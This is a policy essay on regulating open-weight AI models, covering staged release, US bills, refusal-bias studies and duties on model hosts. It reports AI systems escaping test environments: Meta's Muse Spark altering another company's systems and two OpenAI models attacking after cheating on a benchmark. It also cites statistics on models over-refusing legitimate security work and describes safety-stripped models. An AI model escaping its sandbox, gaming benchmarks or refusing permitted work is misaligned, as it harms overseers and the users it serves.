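Z.AI tried a mild form of staged release in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because it judged the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, the company would test and strengthen the model's controls and give selected security partners access to the model in a controlled environment.

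A delay like this can give defenders a head start, because partners with early access can look for flaws in their own products and fix them before attackers have the same tool. Z.AI claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

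Two weeks is a short time for a partner to find a flaw and write and test a correction, and for every customer to install it. Organizations that Z.AI did not select got no head start from the early access. The extra work on safeguards helps only with users who leave them in place, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. The Palo Alto startup has since modified GLM-5.3 to make an unrestricted version.

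The delay also had a fixed length, and Axios mentioned no test result that would have led Z.AI to withhold the weights. Özcan and colleagues would make release depend on a result, however long that took. Z.AI's approach is more like that of security researchers who give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. It suits dangers that defenders can fix quickly, such as many software flaws. It would do much less about a biological threat, against which defense takes years, according to Amodei.

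### What US policy asks of open-weight developers

The US government has its own pre-release review, but it seems to exclude open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan described participation as voluntary. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because a company that declines risks export controls or some other intervention. The administration has disclosed little about the program, but MacCarthy writes that it "apparently" excludes open-weight models, which he attributes partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies.

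If he is right, the review leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, version 1.1, a closed model, gained internet access through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would be strange if publishing the weights excused the newer model from the scrutiny its predecessor faced.

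Congress has several proposals before it, none of which has become law. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, mentions a few studies and reports on cybersecurity that focus on open-source models. Such studies would not require open-weight developers to change anything.

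A Senate draft would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the terms that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, before they had published any text. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

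The power to block a release would matter most for open-weight models, because it is too late to block them once the weights are published. However, the bill would cover only models with the most advanced abilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have such models, and their leading models are closed. An open-weight model a few months behind theirs might fall outside the bill even if it was more capable than any model that had worried the senators in September. To cover such a model reliably, the bill would have to base its threshold on what a model can do rather than on how it ranks against its competitors.

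Campaigners wanted more than a duty of care. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The letter contains no separate request about open weights.

Anthropic circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the government could block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. This fills the gap in Amodei's July statement, but safety advocates were unimpressed. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*,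 Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The outline would require leading developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and have outsiders check their work, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors' announcement, Office of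 Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not distinguish between open and closed models.

If the bill's duties apply to open-weight and closed models alike, they will work less well for open-weight ones. An open-weight developer can write a safety framework and submit to an outside check before release as easily as any other developer, but it can report only the incidents after release that other people tell it about. An emergency order could halt a planned publication, or perhaps make American hosts take a model down, but it could not remove copies from private computers. For open-weight models, the bill's value would depend mostly on how strict the checks before release were.

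### Would developers abroad comply?

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a US law cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the model anyway. Anthropic made a related argument when the government restricted its most advanced models in June, saying that other companies' models already offered the ability in question. The Next Web noted the parallel, writing that restricting one category of model takes the ability away only from people who follow the rules.

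MacCarthy replies that people usually get large models from a repository such as Hugging Face or run them through a cloud company such as Amazon, and that US law can reach both. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. On this view, a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where most people and companies would not look for it. This is plausible for casual users. It is less plausible for the determined groups that matter for the most serious attacks, since Lin and colleagues found a third of the safeguard-free models in their study on other hosting sites as well.

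Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass a safety assessment before anyone may offer it in the United States. This would give developers that want American customers a reason to test their models before publishing them. Developers that give their weights away and earn little from Americans would have much less reason to do so, and may forgo the American market and publish anyway.

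The remaining hope is that China will want controls for its own reasons. Amodei believes limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. There are some signs that China may want controls. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Z.AI also delayed GLM-5.3, though no American law required it to. Neither amounts to an agreement on tests. Export restrictions might also be meant to protect a commercial advantage, and China would then have no reason to apply them to the models that most worry foreign governments.

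Until such an agreement exists, an American rule could delay dangerous open releases but probably not prevent them. A delay has some value if defenders use the time. The options in The Counterfactual's paper are also limited, since nearly all of them would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standardized tests.

### Where to set the threshold

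A rule for "sufficiently capable" models needs a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. Size is the simplest measure but a poor one. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they accept that size is only a rough guide to ability. Experts also disagree about how dangerous models are, even within a single field. In 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences and the American research organization RAND both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But RAND, which looked at general chatbots, was much more alarmed than the Academies, which looked mainly at specialized design tools.

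Anthropic's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are definite, but they describe harm, and a test before release can only measure ability. Estimating harm from ability requires assessors to judge how many people would misuse the model, how far they would get, and what they could have done without it. Two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates. A pass can also go out of date, because people may find better ways to fine-tune or equip a model years after its release.

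Supporters reply that regulators in other fields also set thresholds under uncertainty, and that this one should start low because a government can later allow a release it wrongly blocked but cannot reverse one it wrongly allowed. This argument is sound up to a point, but without a limit it would justify holding back almost any model, since almost any model might turn out to be dangerous in some way. The proposal therefore needs its exemption for less capable models, and a developer would need to know before training began whether its model was likely to qualify.

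### Do large companies gain?

Critics suspect that the leading closed developers want rules that will hold back cheaper competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while seeking to ban everything that makes the models good. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The firm adds that Anthropic's case against China is really about which state holds the technology, not about safety.

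Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his aim. His proposal would also subject Anthropic's own models to the tests. Özcan and colleagues, at a think tank, and MacCarthy, at a university, reached the same view, and none of them sells a closed model. A company's motives are a reason to check its evidence carefully, but they don't make the premises about copying and recall less true.

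The likely effect on competition is a more serious problem than the motive. A large company can spread the cost of tests and safety cases over millions of paying customers, but a small developer that gives its model away cannot. Exempting less capable models does not help a small developer that builds a very capable one. Public money for the tests would reduce this burden, but a closed developer whose model fails can still sell access behind filters, while an open-weight developer may have nothing to release.

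## The case for open models, penalties for misuse and stronger defences

People who oppose limits on release accept that criminals will use some open-weight models. They would still leave the weights available, but punish the criminals and make crimes harder to commit with any tool. Different groups make different parts of this case. The industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign is mainly about access and competition. An alliance that Nvidia launched three days later calls for rules against misuse and quick repair of security flaws.

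### The industry letter

The letter appeared on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories. The original list in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Amazon, according to the updated text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

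Commercial interest explains some of this. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios pointed out, while companies that sell access to closed models lose if AI becomes a cheap commodity. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, but it doesn't commit them to publishing anything.

The Trump administration was considering putting Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist, according to *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. Under the blacklist, Americans would need a license to use those developers' technology. In response, the signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups get computing power. They also wanted public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

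The signatories disagree on that last request with supporters of release limits, who won't wait for proof of harm because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The signatories concede that a developer loses control at release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not explain what should happen if the first demonstrated harm is very large. American Action Forum, which broadly shares their view, also thinks the letter leaves some concerns unanswered.

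### What openness provides

The argument about power starts with customers' dependence on closed services, which they can lose overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day. People who downloaded that model can keep it permanently, which alarms supporters of release limits but gives users a reason to choose open weights.

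Another argument for open models is competition. American Action Forum cites an estimate that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and reports that the telecom company AT&T expects open models to eventually handle 80% of its AI use, up from about 25%. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a few dominant companies could capture their regulators and use the rules to keep newcomers out. It also points out that a search-and-rescue drone needs to run its model locally because it cannot wait for a distant server to reply.

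Openness helps people find problems in models more than it helps them fix those problems. Brookings argues that anyone can scrutinize an open system, and R Street compares open models to Linux, but nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, trace its internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. If they find a fault, they usually can't locate a faulty line and correct it, and the training data that might explain the fault is often secret.

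The most cited example of open models helping defenders is the response to a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. An automated attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

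Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example is an attack that turned out to come from two OpenAI models, which had escaped a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed weights had not prevented the attack, which supports Nvidia's point that the risks are not unique to open models.

The incident provides much weaker support for safety-stripped models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, and neither account mentions anyone removing its refusals. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted services. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving known defenders in advance, as OpenAI has begun to do, though defenders would still have to send sensitive logs to another company.

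### Lawful work that refusals obstruct

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate requests for help with security work. They collected 2,390 such requests from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analyzing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening a system (closing off its weak points before an attacker finds them). The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as similar requests without them.

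The models refused students who said they had permission 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers deleted the claims of permission from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The extra refusals make some sense because criminals make the same claim and a model cannot check it, though an operator that verifies its customers can.

The figures may overstate the problem today, because all three models in the study date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. It may also be possible to reduce refusals without removing safeguards. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, with its ordinary refusal training, refused 6.6% of requests, about a third of the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

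Newer models still make such mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for writing interactive stories, found that Anthropic's Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless prompts because it misclassified them as dangerous cybersecurity content. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. The testers got past some other refusals by trying again or explaining that the material was fictional, so for many writers the result is annoyance and lost time.

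Content moderators' legitimate requests are harder for a model to recognise, because their job involves working with offensive text. A moderator may ask a model to rewrite a hateful message without the hate. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) classes a refusal of that request as false, however hateful the original message is, because it judges refusals by the task requested. It also counts answers with unnecessary moralizing as partial refusals.

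### The neutral-instrument argument

Some people go further and defend models that refuse nothing. They argue that a model only produces text, images or code, and that a person must decide to use it for harm. The same explanation of how malicious software hides can help someone plant it or remove it. A model on a home computer cannot verify who is asking, so its refusals obstruct honest users while a determined criminal finds another source. They conclude that the person who acts should be responsible. The programmer who automated the removal of refusals makes this argument by comparing a model to a search engine. Others add that publishing weights is a form of speech.

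The R Street Institute makes a more moderate version of the argument. It accepts that open-weight models carry risks, as operating systems and encryption software do, but asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can easily use it.

The comparison with a search engine is imperfect because a search engine finds what somebody has already published, while a capable model can write new malicious code for a particular target and correct it when it fails. Sellers who advertise a chatbot as an aid to fraud, and makers of purpose-built abuse tools, also can't easily claim to be neutral. The neutrality argument is strongest for general-purpose models used mostly for lawful purposes.

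Suppliers can reasonably have duties even when most of their customers are honest, as pharmacists and sellers of explosives do. MacCarthy agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that even ordinary use of these models creates foreseeable risks, and that developers should have to reduce those risks whether or not they publish the weights.

### The 2024 advice to monitor

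The US government examined the same disagreement two years before the letter. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds in advance, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and be ready to act.

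The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It also recognised that its advice had a weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a British estimate that the best of them trail closed models by only four to seven months in cybersecurity. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The American and Chinese governments' AI plans both call for open models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe this as a shift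 for the United States.

There is less sign of the monitoring, since the government's pre-release review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption covers those made by American companies. The government has therefore followed the permissive part of the 2024 advice more closely than the part about being ready to act. The American Action Forum still describes the evidence of added risk as limited and sometimes speculative. If nobody collects evidence, it could stay limited for a long time, whatever the actual risk.

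### A bargain over antitrust

One proposal would produce more American open-weight models without forcing any company to publish one. AI companies worry that cooperating on safety could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill intended to remove that worry for legitimate work on security risks. In September, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add an exemption to a defense bill.

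Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, would require companies that claim that protection, a safe harbor from liability, to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers now build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them.

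The evaluation makes this closer to release limits than it first appears, since a model that failed would presumably stay closed. Much would depend on how strict the evaluators were as a promised release date approached. The bargain also works only if companies badly want the exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether rivals who slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. One answer it offered was that existing law can already recognize genuine cooperation. If so, companies have little reason to release their weights in exchange for an exemption.

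### Defenses outside the model

If the weights of capable models are going to circulate, society has to stop harmful acts at a later step. Unlike safeguards inside a model, the defences below work whether a criminal uses a closed model, one with its safeguards removed, or no AI at all.

**Repairing software.** Many attackers need an unfixed software flaw to get into a system. Someone has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up the first step most. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in widely used software. Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations a head start, much as Z.AI later did with GLM-5.3. R Street argues that the ability to find such flaws spread beyond the group within weeks.

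Members of Nvidia's alliance are working on other parts of the process. Nvidia lists a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. It also lists a project from IBM and Red Hat that supplies digitally signed fixes, which users can check for tampering. Installation remains the slow part. A bank may install a fix the same day, while a small clinic may wait months, and an old device whose maker has stopped issuing updates may never get one. Fixes also do not stop an intruder who has tricked an employee into giving up a password.

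Screening DNA orders can stop someone who has instructions for making a virus from getting the material they need. Someone who wants to build a virus from synthetic DNA usually has to order the DNA from a company, which can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse the order.

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that does not. A US framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the end of 2025, no federal law required every American supplier to screen its orders. Screening also cannot stop someone who grows a natural organism, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

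**Fraud controls.** A model can write a convincing message or imitate a relative's voice, but the fraudster still has to collect the money. Banks can check that the name on an account matches the one the customer typed, delay an unusual payment, and freeze the account that receives it. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the name check since October 2025. In Britain, payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving companies share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. American banks have no comparable general duty when a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money, and most of these controls don't cover cryptocurrency payments.

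**Help for victims.** Outside defenses cannot stop someone from making a sexual image of a real person on a home computer, but platforms can block its spread, which adds to the harm. Free services let victims turn an image into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms use to recognize copies without seeing the original. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since May 2026 required platforms to remove such images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim still has to find the image and request its removal, and it can spread through a school before the 48 hours are up. These measures largely do not reach private messages.

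### Do the defenses come in time, and for whom?

Attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, while each of these defenses takes months or years to build. Supporters of openness reply that closing the weights doesn't remove this delay, because criminals also get past the safeguards on closed services. They add that having more defenders with good tools will shorten the delay. This answer is reasonable for software, where finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it, but poor for biology, where Amodei's objection about slow defenses still stands.

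The benefits are also uneven. The technology analyst firm Futurum Group observes in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* that attackers get the same open models without refusals, and that most companies' security teams lack the hardware and skill to run such models themselves. Shared tools and rented computers could help those teams, but they will do little for a pensioner who receives a scam call that imitates her grandson's voice.

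British reimbursement is the best reply to that complaint because it moves the loss from the individual to institutions that can prevent further losses, but it took regulation to achieve this. The industry letter asks for computing power and datasets but not for stronger fraud rules, DNA screening or help for victims, though its signatories may favor all of these. Still, the public campaign for open models has put far more effort into defending access than into funding the protections that would make it safer.

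Prosecution usually begins after someone has been harmed. The authorities can step in sooner when the law allows it, because attempts and conspiracies are crimes in most countries, and so is preparing a biological weapon. Police may also find evidence in payments, deliveries and uploaded files, even when the conversation with the model stayed on one computer. In fraud and harassment, where the same offenders strike repeatedly, catching one can spare many later victims. Prosecution works less well against a gang in a country that will not extradite its members, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

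## The case for duties on model hosts and service providers

Prosecution and stronger defences do little to reduce the supply of unrestricted tools, so another proposal is to regulate the companies that supply them. Nobody can watch what people do with a model on a home computer, but they usually downloaded it from a website. Others use a model on somebody else's server. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, calls model repositories "gatekeepers" and compares them to app stores.

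Mistakes are easier to correct under this approach than under limits on release. A repository can restore a model it should not have removed, and an inference provider can readmit a customer. This approach also doesn't require anyone to predict how dangerous a model will be before its release. But the duties start only once the weights are public, so they can make an unrestricted tool harder to find or rent but can't get rid of it.

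### What each company can see

A duty is useful only if the company can see what it is supposed to act on.

| Company | What it can see | What the law could require | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts, download counts | Remove or label models, restrict downloads by age or identity, answer complaints | Copies people already have, and what they do with them |
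| Download registry | Which models users' software fetches, and how often | Stop listing safety-stripped models, or stop offering them by default | Models from other sources, and use after download |
| Inference provider | The model it runs, the customer's account and usually the requests | Check customers and their ages, filter requests, keep records, report threats | Models that run on other machines |
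| Cloud company | Who rents a machine and how much computing they use | Check identities, suspend customers after a complaint | Usually what the customer runs, and all home computers |

In 2025 emails published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub objected to eSafety's proposal to regulate the code-sharing site as a model host. GitHub said that it could not detect the misuse of models it did not run, and that it blocks ordinary files of more than about 100 megabytes, while most models are many times larger. eSafety replied that the law's only tests are whether users can upload models and whether making models available is one of the site's purposes. It thought the rules also covered supporting code for models stored elsewhere. GitHub can't see what a model produces on someone's computer, but it can read a file's description and act on a complaint from someone who has seen the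 output.

A repository can also learn a lot about a model without running it. Hugging Face works with a security company that scans uploads for malicious code, and people can see the results before downloading, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide for the public. The scan helps protect the downloader's computer but does not show whether the model would help someone attack another computer. To find safety-stripped models, a host could start with the publishers' own labels and then look at each model's ancestry, as Lin and colleagues did. They judged one unlabelled model likely to lack safeguards because its maker had started from a model with none and trained it on three datasets deliberately stripped of safety material. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, so a host would have to test a model before removing it.

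Download registries get less attention than repositories. A registry is a catalogue from which software on a user's computer fetches a model by name. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications it studied mention one registry in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. If the registry removed safety-stripped models, application developers could still get them elsewhere, but installation would take more work.

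### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, a statement by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026). *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes the rules most relevant to hacking, which prohibit content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access to systems, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

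Neither rule clearly covers a general-purpose model whose safeguards have been removed. Its maker may have designed it to answer everything, with no particular interest in breaking into computers. A broad reading of the ban on generating malicious code would cover it, but would also cover many ordinary open-weight models that readily write such code. Hugging Face could not apply that reading consistently without removing some of its most popular models.

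In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the news site Transformer. That is about 0.2% of everything on the site, but the number has grown quickly. An NPR report carried by the New York station WNYC put the number of models described by one common term for removing refusals at over 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

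In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, under a name that did not mention such operations, and an unrestricted version of a Kimi model. Other accounts still marketed models for attacks. One described its GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

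The company may have acted on a complaint about one model and received none about the rest. Or it may base removal on a model's advertised purpose, in which case it should also have removed the models still advertised for attacks. A rule based on advertising is easy to satisfy, since the publisher can upload the same file under a new name. It would also give publishers a reason to drop the labels that researchers use to count these models. The rule still has some value, because an inexperienced criminal is more likely to find a model whose purpose is advertised.

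The harm the remaining models could do is less certain. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate test a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. Because the flaws were already known, the people most at risk are presumably those who have not updated their browsers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He thought offering the result to everyone was different, and that somebody needed to talk to Hugging Face about it.

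Hugging Face has also struggled with other prohibited uses. An investigation described in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) found models on the site that would make sexual images of real people without their consent.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open and support models "from every model builder". Nvidia could easily afford more moderators, and governments can put pressure on a company of its size. But it sells the chips that run these models and has campaigned against restrictions on open weights, so it has little commercial reason to remove more than the law requires.

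### What Australian law requires

Australia has written rules specifically for model repositories. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect that December. A repository's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model will generate child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. If the repository learns that someone has used a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It must also report to the authorities any material on its service that is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia.

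eSafety warned Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from sites like it and used them to make abuse images, some of them depicting real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms for all account holders, not only Australians. The content policy archived by ConductAtlas in August 2026 contains the new duty in almost the same words as the Australian standard. If the company fails to enforce it, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A regulator in a fairly small market thus obtained a rule that applies to the whole site.

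The rule is narrow, however. A repository has to act only when it becomes aware of misuse, and most misuse happens on computers it cannot monitor. The standard requires some other services, but not repositories, to search for known abuse material. The duty to act on a misused model also does not cover malware or fraud, so it would not have required Hugging Face to remove the GLM-5.3 version it took down in October.

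A separate code drafted by the industry, eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), covers age checks. If a service can generate pornography, instructions for violence or similar material, and there is more than a low risk that children will use it to do so, it must check users' ages or prevent such output. A repository need only have suitable terms, enforce them, provide a way to contact it and respond to the regulator. These lighter duties are sensible for a site that only distributes files, since an adult can pass a downloaded model to a child. They are harder to defend when the site also lets visitors run a model in their browser, because those visitors are using it as a chatbot or image generator. The code still treats such a site as a repository.

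The code is also lenient with companies that supply models for other businesses to build into their own products. It classes them as serving enterprises and automatically assigns them its lowest risk level. This category includes some inference providers, which can often see more than a repository.

### Do removals reduce supply?

Removing one model does little if others have already copied it. eSafety ran into this problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator that people had used to make child abuse images. It told GitHub by email that the original might be gone from the site but that the same model, or one substantially the same, was still available. Safety-stripped chatbots survive removal in the same way. 10a Labs found that copies remained after a large account disappeared from Hugging Face.

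Three accounts, though, made just over half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a host could start with them. The company calls this the narrowest point in the supply chain. The host could restrict these accounts without closing them. For example, the largest takes public requests, and the host could require it to decline requests for safety-stripped models. Closing the student's account that 10a Labs describes would also remove thousands of ordinary models.

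The originals are spread somewhat more widely, with 22 accounts responsible for 31% of them. If the big copying accounts stopped, some of the thousand or so smaller ones could take over. Stopping the big accounts would probably still cause a delay and leave fewer versions that suit an ordinary computer. Nobody seems to have measured how long such a delay lasts.

There is also little evidence on whether users move to other hosts. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on other sites as well, so alternatives exist, but this is not evidence that anyone switched because of a removal. The closest thing to a test involves services that make fake nude images. After a warning from eSafety, a British company withdrew three of them from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. In roughly the same period, Australian traffic to another service rose sharply,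 reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month by March 2026, according to eSafety. The regulator does not say that users moved there from the withdrawn services. Even if all those visits came from people who had used the first three, more than half of the original traffic would have stopped or gone somewhere else.

These are websites, so Australians lose access when the operator blocks users in Australia. A downloaded model keeps working after its repository removes it, so removal affects only people who have not yet downloaded it. A repository therefore has the most influence in the first days after a new model appears, before many people have downloaded it.

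### Large models and customer checks

These controls are largely ineffective for small models, because users don't need any company to run them once they have downloaded them. 10a Labs found that 41% of the safety-stripped models in its data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

Few people, however, own a machine that can run a model the size of GLM-5.3. Someone who wants a version with its safeguards removed can rent computing power from a cloud company or pay an inference provider, such as the Palo Alto startup that sells access to one. The startup knows which model it is running and whom it charges, so it cannot make GitHub's objection. A legal duty on inference providers would therefore be most useful for the largest models, which are also generally the most capable.

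The duty could require providers to verify each customer's identity before offering a safety-stripped model, ask for evidence of a lawful purpose when the work involves hacking, and keep records that police could obtain with a warrant. OpenAI already reserves some abilities of its closed models for customers it trusts. Providers can also add filters to models they did not develop. GitHub told eSafety that its own small selection of models comes with content filters that customers cannot turn off.

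Criminals can evade identity checks with stolen documents, and some resellers already offer illicit access to other people's AI accounts. A check would at least give investigators a name or a payment to trace, and it would deter customers who do not want to leave one. It would also be less intrusive than reading every request, which would remove the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to choose open-weight models. A provider could perhaps monitor unverified customers and read verified customers' requests only after receiving a complaint.

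Cloud companies are harder to enlist. They rent out machines and often promise not to look inside them, so a customer running a safety-stripped model may look like one running an online shop. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The reporting requirement would not have covered most of the customers at issue here, who run finished models rather than train them. A more useful rule might require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing to serve a very large model, and to suspend a service once they have good evidence that it sells help with crime.

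### Research, private power and relocation

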